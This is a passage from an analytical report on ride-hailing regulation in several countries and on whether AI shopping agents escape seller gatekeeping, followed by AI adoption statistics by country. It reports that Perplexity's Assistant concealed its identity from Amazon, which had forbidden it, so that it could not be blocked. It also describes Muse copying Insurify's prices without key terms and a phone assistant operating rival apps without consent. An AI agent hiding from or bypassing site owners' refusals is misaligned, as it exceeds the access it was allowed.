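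By January 2022 the government had licensed three firms of this kind, with 420 vehicles between them. Kakao T Blue, a taxi brand run by an affiliate of the messaging company Kakao, had about 30,000. The Bank of Korea concluded in September 2025 that strict conditions made the special licence ineffective in practice (Asia Business Daily, *Autonomous Taxis Blocked by Regulations, Lagging Far Behind US and China*). The bank recommended buying out taxi licences so that new services could enter.

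The ban on Tada's model did not produce a competitive market. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Call Blocking' Abuse*, the competition authority found that Kakao's app handled 96% of general taxi calls made by app in 2022, and that its share of branded taxis had risen from 51% in 2020 to 79%. Kakao had demanded that rival taxi brands pay commission or hand over trip data, and had blocked drivers of two brands that refused, one belonging to Tada and the other to Uber's joint venture with a Korean phone company. In 2024 the authority fined Kakao 72.4 billion won.

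Uber remains small in South Korea, with about 5–8% of taxi hailing in 2025, according to industry estimates in *우버·배민, 한 지붕 아래…배달·모빌리티 지형 흔들까* (Ryu, 2026). In September 2026 the competition authority was reviewing Uber's purchase of Delivery Hero, the German owner of Korea's biggest food-delivery app, which had 23 million monthly users in July. Uber could reach critical mass more cheaply by offering taxis to those users than by recruiting passengers one by one.

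### Japan: private drivers who work for taxi firms

In 2015 Japan's transport ministry ended Uber's trial with private drivers in the city of Fukuoka after about a month, and Uber went on to work in Japan mainly as a taxi app. In April 2024 the government let ordinary people carry passengers in their own cars, but only under a taxi company's management and only in areas and at times with too few taxis.

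By 27 July 2025, 143 of Tokyo's 307 taxi firms had taken part in Japan's version of ride-sharing, according to the ministry's *日本版ライドシェア（道路運送法第78条第3号の自家用車活用事業）の実施事業者数* (2025). In Osaka, 105 of 176 firms had taken part, and 76 of the 105 had joined between February and April, around the opening of the World Expo there. In Sendai, only 9 of 42 had.

Firms that take part may run very few cars, so these figures are a poor guide to use. A trial in the resort city of Shima gives a better idea of scale. The city allowed about three private cars a night from 6 pm to midnight between July and September 2024. They made 2.8 of the 64.9 trips a day, or about 4%. But they accounted for 19% of the trips that taxis and private cars accepted between 11 pm and midnight, when fewer taxis were working.

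The government judges the scheme mainly by whether passengers can get a car. Its July 2026 review, *自家用車活用事業等のモニタリング及び検証*, lists the figures the government publishes, including weekly counts of drivers, cars and trips, and the hourly share of app requests matched with a car in 12 urban areas. In 2024 the government relaxed the limits during rain, extreme heat, large events and train delays.

Taxi owners have supported this version of ride-hailing, which poses little threat to them because only taxi firms can run the extra cars. In *Taxi Today in Japan 2026* (2026), the owners' national federation calls for the scheme to spread to places with poor transport, and for an end to illegal private taxis. Japan had 192,592 taxis in fiscal year 2024, according to the ministry's *タクシーを巡る諸情勢について* (2025).

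### A closed market or a taxi app

People often describe Uber as banned in countries where its app still works. "Banned" can mean that the company had to leave, as it did in Hungary from 2016 to 2024, or only that it cannot use unlicensed drivers.

| Country | Can private drivers work without a taxi or hire-car licence? | How Uber operates | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | yes, in most cities | private drivers | about 86% of New York trips by Uber, Lyft or yellow taxi (2023) |
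| Sweden | no, since 2016 | licensed drivers, fare set by the app | – |
| Germany | no, since 2014–15 | hire cars and taxis | – |
| Denmark | no | left in 2017, returned in 2025 with licensed taxis | – |
| Hungary | no | left in 2016, returned in 2024 with licensed taxis | – |
| South Korea | only for a few specially licensed firms | taxi app | about 5–8% of taxi hailing (2025) |
| Japan | only under a taxi firm | mainly a taxi app | private cars made 4% of trips in Shima's trial (2024) |

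The New York figure comes from the city's taxi regulator, which records every trip. In 2023 it counted about 232 million trips with Uber and its rival Lyft, and about 38 million in yellow taxis. Ride-hailing has clearly overtaken taxis there, though the figures leave out a smaller number of trips in other hired cars, and New York is not typical of American cities.

Sweden and Germany could also pass the test for ride-hailing, since Uber sets fares in both, but without trip counts it is impossible to tell whether they do. In South Korea, Kakao dominates hailing by app, but most of the taxis it finds charge regulated fares. Its 96% share also leaves out passengers who hail a taxi in the street. The app had 11.4 million monthly users in early 2022, roughly a quarter of the adult population, so taxi apps as a whole may not handle most taxi trips there.

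When a country closes its market to a ride-hailing app, passengers lose the map, the fare quoted in advance and the automatic payment. They keep most of these if the app works through licensed taxis, but they don't get the extra cars that private drivers would bring.

The difference matters even more to taxi owners. The New York medallion lost about 80% of its value in two years as private drivers entered the market. In Seoul, an owner-driver's taxi licence still sold for an average of 106 million won, about $77,000, in July 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Korea needs to fix mobility market before robotaxis arrive* (2026). Half of these drivers are 65 or older, and many presumably count on selling the licence when they retire.

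### Did the rules decide?

The rules determined which form ride-hailing took. Tada closed while it was growing, UberPop disappeared from Germany, and Uber returned to Hungary and Denmark only with licensed taxis. But Uber broke the rules in many American cities too, and the rules changed there. Sweden had lighter rules than the United States before Uber arrived and stricter ones a few years later. The rules alone don't explain why some governments enforced theirs and others rewrote them.

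Drapalova and Wegrich looked for a pattern in 99 cities in 21 EU countries. They classified each city's response to Uber and to the home-rental company Airbnb in 2019 and again in 2022. Their percentages imply the following counts for Uber:

| City's response to Uber | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote new rules | 49 | 15 |
| Enforced existing rules | 19 | 60 |
| Banned it | 11 | 14 |
| Did nothing | 20 | 9 |

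The 2022 column covers 98 cities and is based on the assumption that all bans that year concerned Uber, as they did in 2019. Drapalova and Wegrich conclude that cities stood up to Uber more often over time. That may be right, but some of the change could come from how the categories are defined. A city that wrote rules in 2018 and applied them in 2022 would seem to belong in the first row in 2019 and the second row in 2022. The study also cannot show whether new rules were looser or tighter than the old ones.

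Uber's presence changed much less than cities' legal responses to it. It operated in 66 of the cities in 2019 and 64 in 2022, while the number of cities enforcing existing rules tripled. Most of the enforcing cities were therefore making Uber comply rather than driving it out. In 2019 Uber was absent from 33 cities, but only 11 had banned it, so at least 22 lacked it for some other reason. Some may have been too small to interest the company.

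National governments usually made the important decisions, and city rules on ride-hailing mostly matched national ones except in Spain and Italy. Barcelona allowed ride-hailing apps but limited the number of cars and required passengers to wait 15 minutes after booking, which removed much of the advantage of using an app. There were local exceptions in other countries too, such as the Czech city of Brno, which banned Uber within days of its launch while Prague let it operate.

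### Or the quality and price of taxis?

If taxis are scarce or expensive, passengers have more to gain from an alternative. Thelen notes that many American cities had old taxis and poor public transport, which probably helped Uber. Limits on taxi numbers also pushed up costs. At 5% interest, a $1.3 million medallion costs its owner $65,000 a year. If the taxi makes 10,000 trips a year, that is $6.50 a trip, an expense that a private driver does not have. (The interest rate and number of trips are assumptions.)

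The same calculation for a Seoul licence, assuming one driver makes 5,000 trips a year, gives about 1,060 won, or less than a dollar. Uber therefore had much more room to undercut taxis in New York than any company would have in Seoul. Tada nevertheless attracted 1.7 million users, although it charged more than taxis and the country had long had too many of them, so people must have wanted better service. This demand did not save Tada, but it helped Kakao, which could offer app booking through taxis that were already legal.

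Expensive licences also give taxi owners more reason to resist. New York's medallion owners stood to lose far more than Seoul's drivers, but they still failed to keep Uber out. The state of a city's taxi service seems to explain how much passengers want an alternative better than it explains whether governments allow one. Testing this would require data on waiting times, refused rides and fares in each city from before Uber arrived, since an app changes all three.

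### Or speed?

In a lecture reported by STIAS, Thelen said governments must act quickly. Germany and Japan fit this advice, because both stopped private drivers within months. In an earlier talk, described in ASU News' *Uber a 'shared shock' around the world that created a perfect experiment*, she said consumers played no part in the German dispute. The early court orders had kept their numbers small and moved the argument into the courtroom, where their views would have counted for little anyway.

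South Korea and Denmark fit the pattern less well, because Tada and Uber lost there even though they had had time to grow. Tada had been growing for about 17 months when South Korea's parliament acted. Uber had spent more than two years in Denmark, where, by its own count, it had about 300,000 users, or 5% of the population.

The number of votes at stake helps explain the Korean result. South Korea has about 250,000 taxis, and parliament voted on Tada less than six weeks before a general election. If every taxi driver but only one app user in fifty based their vote on the issue, as in the invented city described earlier, Tada's users would have accounted for 34,000 votes and taxi drivers for 250,000, assuming one driver per taxi. Tada would have needed 12.5 million users to match the drivers' votes. Its fast growth was not enough in a country with so many taxi drivers, where a single parliament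 could decide for everyone.

Moving quickly helped Uber more in American cities, where passengers could put pressure directly on a mayor or council. In London, after the transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, an online petition collected 500,000 signatures within hours, but it was a court that restored the licence the next year.

A large user base protects a company better against a ban than against limits. In 2015, New York's mayor dropped a plan to cap the number of Uber cars after the company rallied its users against the plan. Three years later, when many more New Yorkers used the service, the city imposed a cap. By then the debate was about traffic and drivers' pay, and passengers could support the cap without fearing they would lose the app.

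## Whether AI agents need the same permissions

Uber needed drivers and some legal way to carry passengers in every country it entered. A comparison site needs insurers to join it. An AI agent that shops for someone appears to need neither kind of permission, since it can open an insurer's website, fill in the form and read the price as the customer would. Economists, companies and courts disagree about how far this frees it from the obstacles earlier intermediaries faced.

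### Why AI agents might escape the old obstacles

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist largely because using a market is expensive. Buyers have to find out prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, apply this idea to AI agents. Much of the expense is human time, and software could do the same work for very little. (One of the five co-authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has a large stake in the question.)

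They expect people to use AI agents either to make better choices or to make similar or slightly worse ones with far less effort. Suppose a driver's renewal price is £500. An hour of phoning insurers would find a policy for £400, while an AI agent would find one for £420 almost at once. If the driver values the hour at £30, they gain £70 by searching in person and £80 by using the agent, even though the agent's policy is more expensive. A driver who values the hour at £120 would not search in person but would still gain £80 from the agent.

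Much of what looks like habit may be this kind of effort. An AI agent could check the whole market at every renewal without the driver having to remember. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to reduce profits most in markets where firms benefit from customers' mistakes, such as signing a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they call.

A general AI agent may also avoid the problem of critical mass. In the earlier payment-card example, half of shoppers wanted to use the card but only 40% of shops accepted it. If an AI agent can use every seller's website, the 40% becomes 100%, and half of all purchases could go through it without any seller signing up. The British comparison sites built their audience with years of television advertising, but the maker of a general agent doesn't have to build an audience for each market, because someone who starts using a chatbot to write letters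 may later ask it about car insurance.

Refusing to take part would also protect a large insurer less against AI agents than against comparison sites. The hypothetical insurer with a million customers stayed off a comparison site to avoid losing 50,000 of them to cheaper rivals. If enough rivals give AI agents a price, an agent can compare those prices with the renewal letter in the customer's inbox. The insurer would then lose those customers whether or not it let agents use its own website. Letting them in would gain it £500,000 from new customers, so it would have no reason to keep them out.

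### Why they might meet the same gatekeepers

All of this assumes that sellers cannot stop AI agents from using their websites. But a seller can forbid them in its terms of service, detect and block them, or sue the company that makes them. If 60% of sellers keep AI agents out, the share of purchases in the example falls to 20%, and an AI agent is no more useful than a card that few shops accept.

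Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" AI agents, which customers take from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a site lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A customer's own agent can compare rival sites and keeps what it knows about the customer's tastes, but a site may slow it down or give it less information. A site's agent works smoothly there and has access to better data, but it may steer customers towards whatever earns the site most, and the site has little reason to let it mention a cheaper offer elsewhere.

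Sellers have several reasons to prefer their own AI agents. They pay to collect, check and protect information that an outside agent uses for free. Many also earn money from advertisements, which are less likely to influence software that reads a page for someone than the person reading it directly. Google gave up its comparison service when it had advertising income to protect, and an online shop that sells advertising space has a similar reason to turn AI agents away. Makers of AI agents may see these restrictions as an attempt to avoid competition.

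AI agents could therefore develop in an open or a closed way. In an open system, any customer's AI agent could deal with any seller's, much as any browser can open any website. Many companies would first have to agree on technical standards and on ways to tell honest AI agents from fraudulent ones. In a closed system, a few companies that already run phones, app stores or chatbots would decide which sellers their AI agents could deal with. These companies could screen out frauds and compensate customers for mistakes, but they could also charge sellers for access.

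An AI agent that clicks through pages made for people fits neither system well. It can request only what the forms on those pages allow, and it works only if the seller doesn't notice or doesn't object.

### Insurance shoppers and chatbots

A monthly survey by Consumer Intelligence began to measure AI use in 2026. Insurance Times reports how British customers looked for cover between February and April:

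| Method | Home insurance | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison sites | 94% | 94% |
| Insurers' websites | 46% | 44% |
| Insurers' apps | 25% | 20% |
| AI tools | 19% | 15% |
| Brokers | 17% | 17% |
| Telephone | 17% | 14% |

Within months, AI tools had reached about the same level as brokers and the telephone. But the percentages add up to far more than 100 because people use several methods, and most people who consulted AI also used a comparison site. If 94% of car insurance shoppers used a comparison site and 15% used AI, at least 9% used both, which is three-fifths of the AI users. For home insurance the minimum is about two-thirds. The survey also covers looking for insurance rather than buying it, and Catherine Carey of Consumer Intelligence called the results a first indication.

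People used AI more when they had more money at stake. Among home-insurance shoppers with premiums above £1,000, 64% used it. Among car-insurance shoppers, use peaked at 37% for premiums of £700 to £800, compared with 10–20% for premiums below £500. This pattern fits need better than novelty as the reason people shop with AI. Age may explain part of the pattern in car insurance, since young drivers pay high premiums and probably use AI more.

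MoneySuperMarket launched an app inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in February 2026. Insurance Business' *MoneySuperMarket brings AI-powered comparison to ChatGPT* reports that existing customers who connect their accounts can get a car-insurance quote from details the site already holds. New customers can get an estimate after five questions, according to City AM's *Money Supermarket integrates with ChatGPT in battle to fend off AI threat*. A full quote requires 49 pieces of information, though an estimate is not a price at which the driver can buy. MoneySuperMarket also says the app can explain complicated policy wording.

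The Spanish insurer Tuio began offering home quotes in ChatGPT in February, and Aviva did the same in April. GoCompare added a comparison tool in May. In October the American home insurer Kin adopted WebMCP, a technical standard that lets a website offer its functions directly to AI agents, so the agents don't have to click through its pages. *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (Recamara, 2026) reports that ChatGPT could then get Kin quotes for homeowners.

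Installing each company's app may itself put customers off. Sten Saar, who runs the British motor insurer Zego, called downloading ChatGPT plugins a "painful process" (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Zego's Saar laments 'painful process' of ChatGPT plugins*). He thinks firms should focus on making themselves easy for AI to find.

### Insurify opens one door and closes another

Insurify, the American comparison site, launched what people in the trade thought was the first insurance app in ChatGPT early in 2026, and the news briefly shook American insurance shares. On 23 September it blocked Muse, the personal AI agent of Facebook's owner Meta. Hemenway (2026), in *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*, reports Insurify's complaint that Muse copied prices from the site but left out the limits of cover, deductibles, discounts and disclosures. (A deductible is the part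 of a claim that the driver pays.)

The complaint has some merit. Suppose one policy costs $1,000 with a $2,000 deductible and another costs $1,150 with a $500 deductible. A list ranked only by price puts the $1,000 policy first. But after an accident that costs $5,000 to repair, the driver with that policy has paid $3,000 in total, and the driver with the other has paid $1,650.

Insurify also had a commercial reason to object, because a site that earns money from sales gains nothing when an AI agent takes its prices and shows them elsewhere. Insurify said that the same standard applied to any AI agent and that it would work with Meta on a version that met it. In October Insurify (2026) announced that it was joining the AI company Sierra and other technology firms to develop AI insurance shopping. By 3 December Insurify and The Zebra, another American comparison site, had conditionally opened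 their marketplaces to personal AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026).

Permission therefore still matters, but it has become easier to get. Insurify refused an AI agent that took its quotes without asking but admitted others that accepted its terms. If an important insurer stays off Insurify, an AI agent that relies on the site has to get that insurer's price some other way, and the insurer can still refuse. Missing insurers also held back American comparison sites, and AI agents have not yet solved that problem.

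### Regulation favours partners who already have a licence

In Britain, companies that arrange or advise on insurance sales normally need authorisation from the FCA, and comparison sites have it. Their trade body has asked the authorities to regulate AI tools too. The request fits Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation that limits competition, since the rule would impose on new rivals a cost that the sites already bear. It could still be a good rule, because a chatbot that recommends the wrong policy can leave a driver without cover.

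An AI company can avoid the expense of becoming an insurance broker by sending customers to an existing broker. Uber similarly returned to Hungary and Denmark by working with licensed taxi companies. The incentive is stronger in the United States, where the AI company would otherwise need a licence in each state where it sold insurance.

The old intermediaries are also trying to write the technical rules. On 2 December 2026 the trade press reported that MoneySuperMarket would bring its comparison service to dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents (Visavadia (2026), in *MoneySuperMarket brings insurance price comparison to ChatGPT*). A day later, McGee (2026) reported in *Compare the Market launches AI agentic finance protocol* that Compare the Market was launching an open protocol, a published set of technical rules, for AI agents that help people shop for financial products.

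ClearScore, a British company that introduces borrowers to lenders, has written a protocol for credit. ClearScore's *Agentic Credit Broking Protocol* is meant to solve the problem that chatbots cannot handle the disclosures, consent and advice that regulated lending involves, so a borrower who begins in a chatbot is sent to another site to finish. ClearScore's *New standard for AI agents to present eligible credit offers* warns that AI agents may make recommendations outside the rules. These companies know the regulations well, but a protocol written by a broker is also likely to keep a role for brokers.

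### Amazon against Perplexity

In 2025, the American AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Ninth Circuit, 2026), Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Browsers send each website a line of text that identifies them. Perplexity chose not to use one that would have shown Amazon when the Assistant was active and allowed Amazon to block it.

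Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. The appeals court suspended that order and then cancelled it on 4 August.

The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant was a tool rather than a person, and that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. In their view, it was the shopper who entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

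The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point, and sent the case back to the district court. Rijo (2026) points out in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. The reasoning may also protect only AI agents that run on the shopper's own computer. In 2016 the same appeals court held the company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. An AI agent that logs in to a shop from its maker's servers may resemble Power Ventures more than Comet.

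The European rulings on Uber and Star Taxi App made a similar distinction. In both places, a company that leaves more of the activity to its users is harder to exclude. This creates a trade-off for AI agents, because an agent that does more for the customer without supervision looks less like the customer's tool.

On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court, alleging that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's, contrary to what Perplexity had told the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If the district court agrees, the argument that only the shopper entered the store would be much weaker.

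Amazon also blocked Muse from its store that month. It had launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it now offers agents to its customers while trying to stop some of them from bringing their own. Losing the appeal removed one way for Amazon to keep outside agents out, but did not require it to let them in.

### A phone assistant that the apps locked out

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, tried to avoid asking other app companies for permission by working with a phone maker. In December 2025 it released a trial version of an assistant based on its chatbot, Doubao, on a ZTE phone. ZTE had given the assistant deep access to the phone's operating system, so it could look at the screen and tap through other companies' apps without their cooperation, for example to compare the price of a product in several shops.

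Within days, users had trouble logging in to WeChat, the messaging and payment app of ByteDance's rival Tencent, after the assistant had operated it. Some reported similar problems with apps from Alibaba, China's biggest online shopping company. ByteDance stopped the assistant from using WeChat, then restricted it in banking and payment apps and in some games.

Software that can open anyone's payment app is a security risk, so the apps' owners had a legitimate reason to object. They also had their own AI products. In January 2026 Alibaba connected its chatbot, Qwen, to its shopping, travel and payment services, an almost pure example of the closed arrangement. Qwen users can buy from Alibaba's shops by chatting, but Alibaba has no obvious reason to have the chatbot look for better prices at competitors.

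The Chinese apps succeeded without a law or a court order. WeChat is so widely used that few people would keep a phone on which it did not work properly. A small shop that blocked the assistant would only have lost sales. The same difference in power let large insurers stay off comparison sites while small ones joined.

### Who approves the payment

Even when a seller welcomes AI agents, a person may still have to approve the payment. European Union rules that took effect in 2019, and which Britain kept after leaving, require most online payers to prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online purchase, the approval must also apply to a particular amount and payee. An AI agent can choose a £420 car policy and fill in the form, but the bank will usually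 still ask the driver to approve paying £420 to that insurer.

This is a minor obstacle for insurance, since touching a phone once a year takes a few seconds. It matters more to an AI agent that makes many purchases or has to buy a concert ticket while its user is asleep. The rules allow some exceptions, including many payments below €30 and regular payments to the same company after the customer has approved the first one.

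India's rules also normally require customers to authenticate online payments, but UPI's operator is testing a way to get approval in advance. In October 2025 it began a pilot with OpenAI and the payment company Razorpay that lets people shop in ChatGPT and pay by UPI. A customer can set aside a sum for a particular shop, and later purchases draw on it without separate approval.

The United States has no general rule that customers must approve each online payment in two ways, so card companies and sellers have more freedom to decide how payments are approved. Buddy, an American insurance technology company, lets some AI agents get a quote, take out a policy and pay for it, though only in early access. PYMNTS found that 49% of interested consumers would let an AI assistant handle both routine and large purchases. That figure excludes people who were not interested, so it is a poor guide to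 how many Americans would let an AI agent pay with their card.

### Replacing the comparison site or sitting on top of it

AI agents have so far removed more obstacles for customers than for sellers. They shorten forms, can remember renewal dates and already have users who came to them for other purposes. Large sellers can still keep them out, and in regulated markets someone in the chain still needs a licence. Agents also don't create a need for an intermediary, so a person whose supplier is already cheap and convenient gains as little from an AI agent as from any other intermediary.

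For now, this pattern makes an AI agent a new layer on top of the comparison site. The consulting firm Deloitte says British sites such as MoneySuperMarket have added a conversational interface to their existing service, but customers still buy through established channels. It also thinks AI agents that compare insurers directly could bypass much of what the sites do. Investors took that threat seriously in February, when shares in MoneySuperMarket's owner, Mony Group, fell to their lowest in 13 years. A spokesperson called AI "more of an opportunity than a threat".

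A British AI agent that bypassed the comparison sites and went directly to an insurer would usually find the same price, because of the narrow clauses in insurers' contracts with the sites. The insurer would keep the money it saved on the site's fee. The customer would save money only if the insurer sold a different policy on its own website, as Direct Line does, or if the clause did not cover sales through AI agents.

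An AI agent that sits between customers and comparison sites can still take much of the sites' revenue. Insurers found it hard to leave a comparison site because many drivers checked only one. If people come to rely on a single AI agent, comparison sites will find it just as hard to leave that agent. If half of Compare the Market's sales began with an AI agent whose owner took £15 of each £42 fee, the site would earn an average of £34.50 a policy. An AI company needs only one comparison site, and Britain has four large ones, so it could ask them to bid against each other.

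Mony Group is preparing for this by becoming a different kind of intermediary. Insurance Age's *PCW to launch “UK first AI-enabled digital broker”* (2026) reports that the company plans an AI-enabled broker that would let members compare, buy, manage and renew insurance within the MoneySuperMarket app, starting with car insurance. A driver who renews there each year would not need to use ChatGPT to find insurance.

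## Where AI has spread so far, by country

Companies use the name "AI agent" for two different kinds of product. One chooses or buys things for a person, which can lead to disputes with sellers, as Perplexity's Assistant did with Amazon. The other does work inside a firm, such as writing software or checking invoices.

### Agents that buy and agents that work

A buying agent stands between buyer and seller, so it can meet the same obstacles as a comparison site or Uber, but an agent that does a firm's own work doesn't need an outside seller's consent. For example, an accountancy firm that wants an agent to match its clients' invoices with payments can pay an AI company and let the agent read records the firm already holds. Its clients don't have to sign up, and rival accountants can't block the agent by refusing to take part. The firm's accounting software supplier could restrict what agents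 do in its software, but it would risk losing a paying customer.

Working agents therefore have more in common with computers or electric motors. A factory owner in 1900 could buy a motor without asking anyone's permission, but reorganizing the factory around it was harder. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The big gains came mostly in the 1920s, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work to suit.

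### Three ways of counting users

The widest count comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, pictures or code) in each period. Microsoft starts with anonymous data from its own software, then adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. The world figure for April to June 2026 was 18.8%. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%, according to the Emirati newspaper البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). Ireland, France and Norway each had nearly 50%, South Korea 40.6%, the United States 33% and Germany 32.3%.

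Some of these estimates are rough. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft gives many countries in sub-Saharan Africa their region's average because it has too little data on them. Data is also limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure counts users but not how much they use AI.

The AI company Anthropic instead measures the amount of use, but only of its own model, Claude. Its index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a country with 2% of those people and 4% of the use scores 2. The table shows figures from the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) alongside those from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

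| Country | People aged 15–64 who used generative AI, January–March 2026 | Claude use relative to population, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 63.4% | 4.57 |
| New Zealand | 43.0% | 4.05 |
| Britain | 42.2% | 2.67 |
| Australia | 39.5% | 4.10 |
| Israel | 38.1% | 7 |
| Canada | 37.3% | 2.91 |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 3.73 |
| United States | 31.3% | 3.62 |

Britain is well ahead of the United States in AI use (first column) but well behind in Claude use (second column). Dividing the second column by the first suggests that Claude use per AI user was about 1.8 times as high in America, though the columns are half a year apart. About a third of conversations with Claude concern programming and related work, so the index favours countries with many programmers. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in China. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that research on AI agents has the same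 bias because it relies mostly on American platforms.

A third measure uses web traffic. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (Mollins and colleagues, June 2026) divides the number of visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini by each country's whole population. The average share across the countries in the OECD's AI partnership rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. Singapore was again near the top, with 63%. Microsoft's figure for Singapore is almost the same, but the OECD's implies more users because its population includes children and pensioners. The method misses people who use AI only inside other programs.

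### The reverse of mobile money

AI use rises with income, whereas mobile money did best in poor countries. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), the technical paper behind Microsoft's figures, found a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings by AI use and by income per head, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In Anthropic's data, a country with 1% more income per head uses Claude about 0.7% more per person. On that pattern, a country with ten times the income per head of another would use Claude about five times as much per person.

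One reason is that M-Pesa worked on the cheapest phones, while a chatbot requires an internet connection. Microsoft's first-quarter figures for 2026 allow a rough estimate of how much this matters:

| | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.8 |
| People with internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.4 |
| AI users as a share of people with internet access | 31% | 23% | 1.3 |

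More than half of the gap in AI use between the richer and poorer groups of countries disappears when the comparison covers only people who are online. However, Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its estimates, so some of the link between internet access and AI use comes from the method.

How people use AI also varies with a country's income. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that schooling was the main purpose for most early users in two-thirds of countries, and that it mattered more in poorer countries, while leisure was more common in richer ones. Students may be turning to chatbots where good teaching is scarce, which would fit the explanation based on need. Or students may be among the few people in poorer countries who have both a reason to try AI and an internet connection.

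Need could still lead AI to spread as mobile money did, since M-Pesa also reached richer Kenyans before poorer ones. So far there is little sign of this. Anthropic (2026) found in its January edition that countries with little Claude use had not caught up between August and November 2025. Microsoft reports that the gap in AI use between North and South widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. The ratio between the two barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.78, because use grew at about the same rate in both groups, from a lower start in the South.

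A country's mix of jobs is only weakly related to how much it uses Claude overall. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) estimates how much of each country's work AI could affect and compares this with Claude use, after adjusting for income, internet access and region. Countries with more such work used Claude more for work (correlations of about 0.5), but not more overall (−0.12 to −0.16). The mix of jobs matters much more within the United States, where incomes differ less. Anthropic found that the share of computer and mathematical workers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the differences in Claude use between states.

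### Rules, language and habit

Countries with stricter AI rules do not consistently use AI less. The European Union has a broad AI law and the United States has no federal equivalent, yet in early 2026 eight EU countries, including Ireland, France and Spain, ranked above the United States in Microsoft's list. Denmark, Germany, Poland and Italy came just below it. The same EU law applies in countries with adoption rates from 30% to 48%. Japan, whose 2025 AI law contains no penalties, had a rate of only 24.7% in the second quarter, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

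Counts of AI users are a weak test of the explanation based on rules. The EU's AI law puts most of its duties on companies that develop AI or use it for risky purposes, and people don't need a licence to ask a chatbot everyday questions. The rules that could stop a buying agent are those on payments and on selling insurance, and the counts don't measure their effect.

Some countries use AI much more or much less than their incomes would suggest. Denmark is about twice as rich as Spain at market exchange rates, but 31.2% of Danes used AI in early 2026, compared with 44.2% of Spaniards. The United States is richer than the Emirates, but its share of people using AI is less than half as large. البيان, a newspaper owned by Dubai's state media company, attributes the Emirates' lead to government investment, digital infrastructure and a national strategy. A ranking cannot show which of these policies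 worked, if any did.

Microsoft attributes the rapid growth in Asia to AI models improving in Asian languages. South Korea's share rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. By the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's share had reached 40.6%. Japan's share also grew by a third between early 2025 and early 2026. But Japan still has far fewer users than the United States, even though GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English on one demanding knowledge test. Either people take a while to notice that a product has improved, or something other than language is holding Japan back.

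Critical mass explains these data poorly, because countries' shares do not cluster at the extremes. Below the top two, shares in Microsoft's leading 25 countries decline fairly smoothly from 48.6% to 30.2%, and the world total has risen by one or two points at each count. This makes sense, because a chatbot is as useful to the first user in a town as to the thousandth. Habit explains the data no better, since Americans were slow to adopt comparison sites and phone payments but quick to adopt ride-hailing, and are among the heaviest users of Claude.

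### Do organisations set the pace?

Countries rank differently by business use of AI than by individual use. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The share was 42% in Denmark and 8% in Poland, but individual Danes and Poles were almost equally likely to use AI in early 2026, at 31.2% and 31.0%. People in both countries can open a chatbot equally easily, while adoption by employers seems to depend on things that differ between the countries, such as the size of firms and how much of their work is already on computers.

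In the United States, about a quarter of businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. This isn't directly comparable with the European figure, because the American survey is more recent and includes the smallest firms. Managers may also not know what their staff use. Microsoft found that workers in Taiwan were adopting AI faster than their companies were changing their strategies (Chong, 2026, *Taiwan outpaces world in AI adoption, but firms lack strategy, Microsoft finds*).

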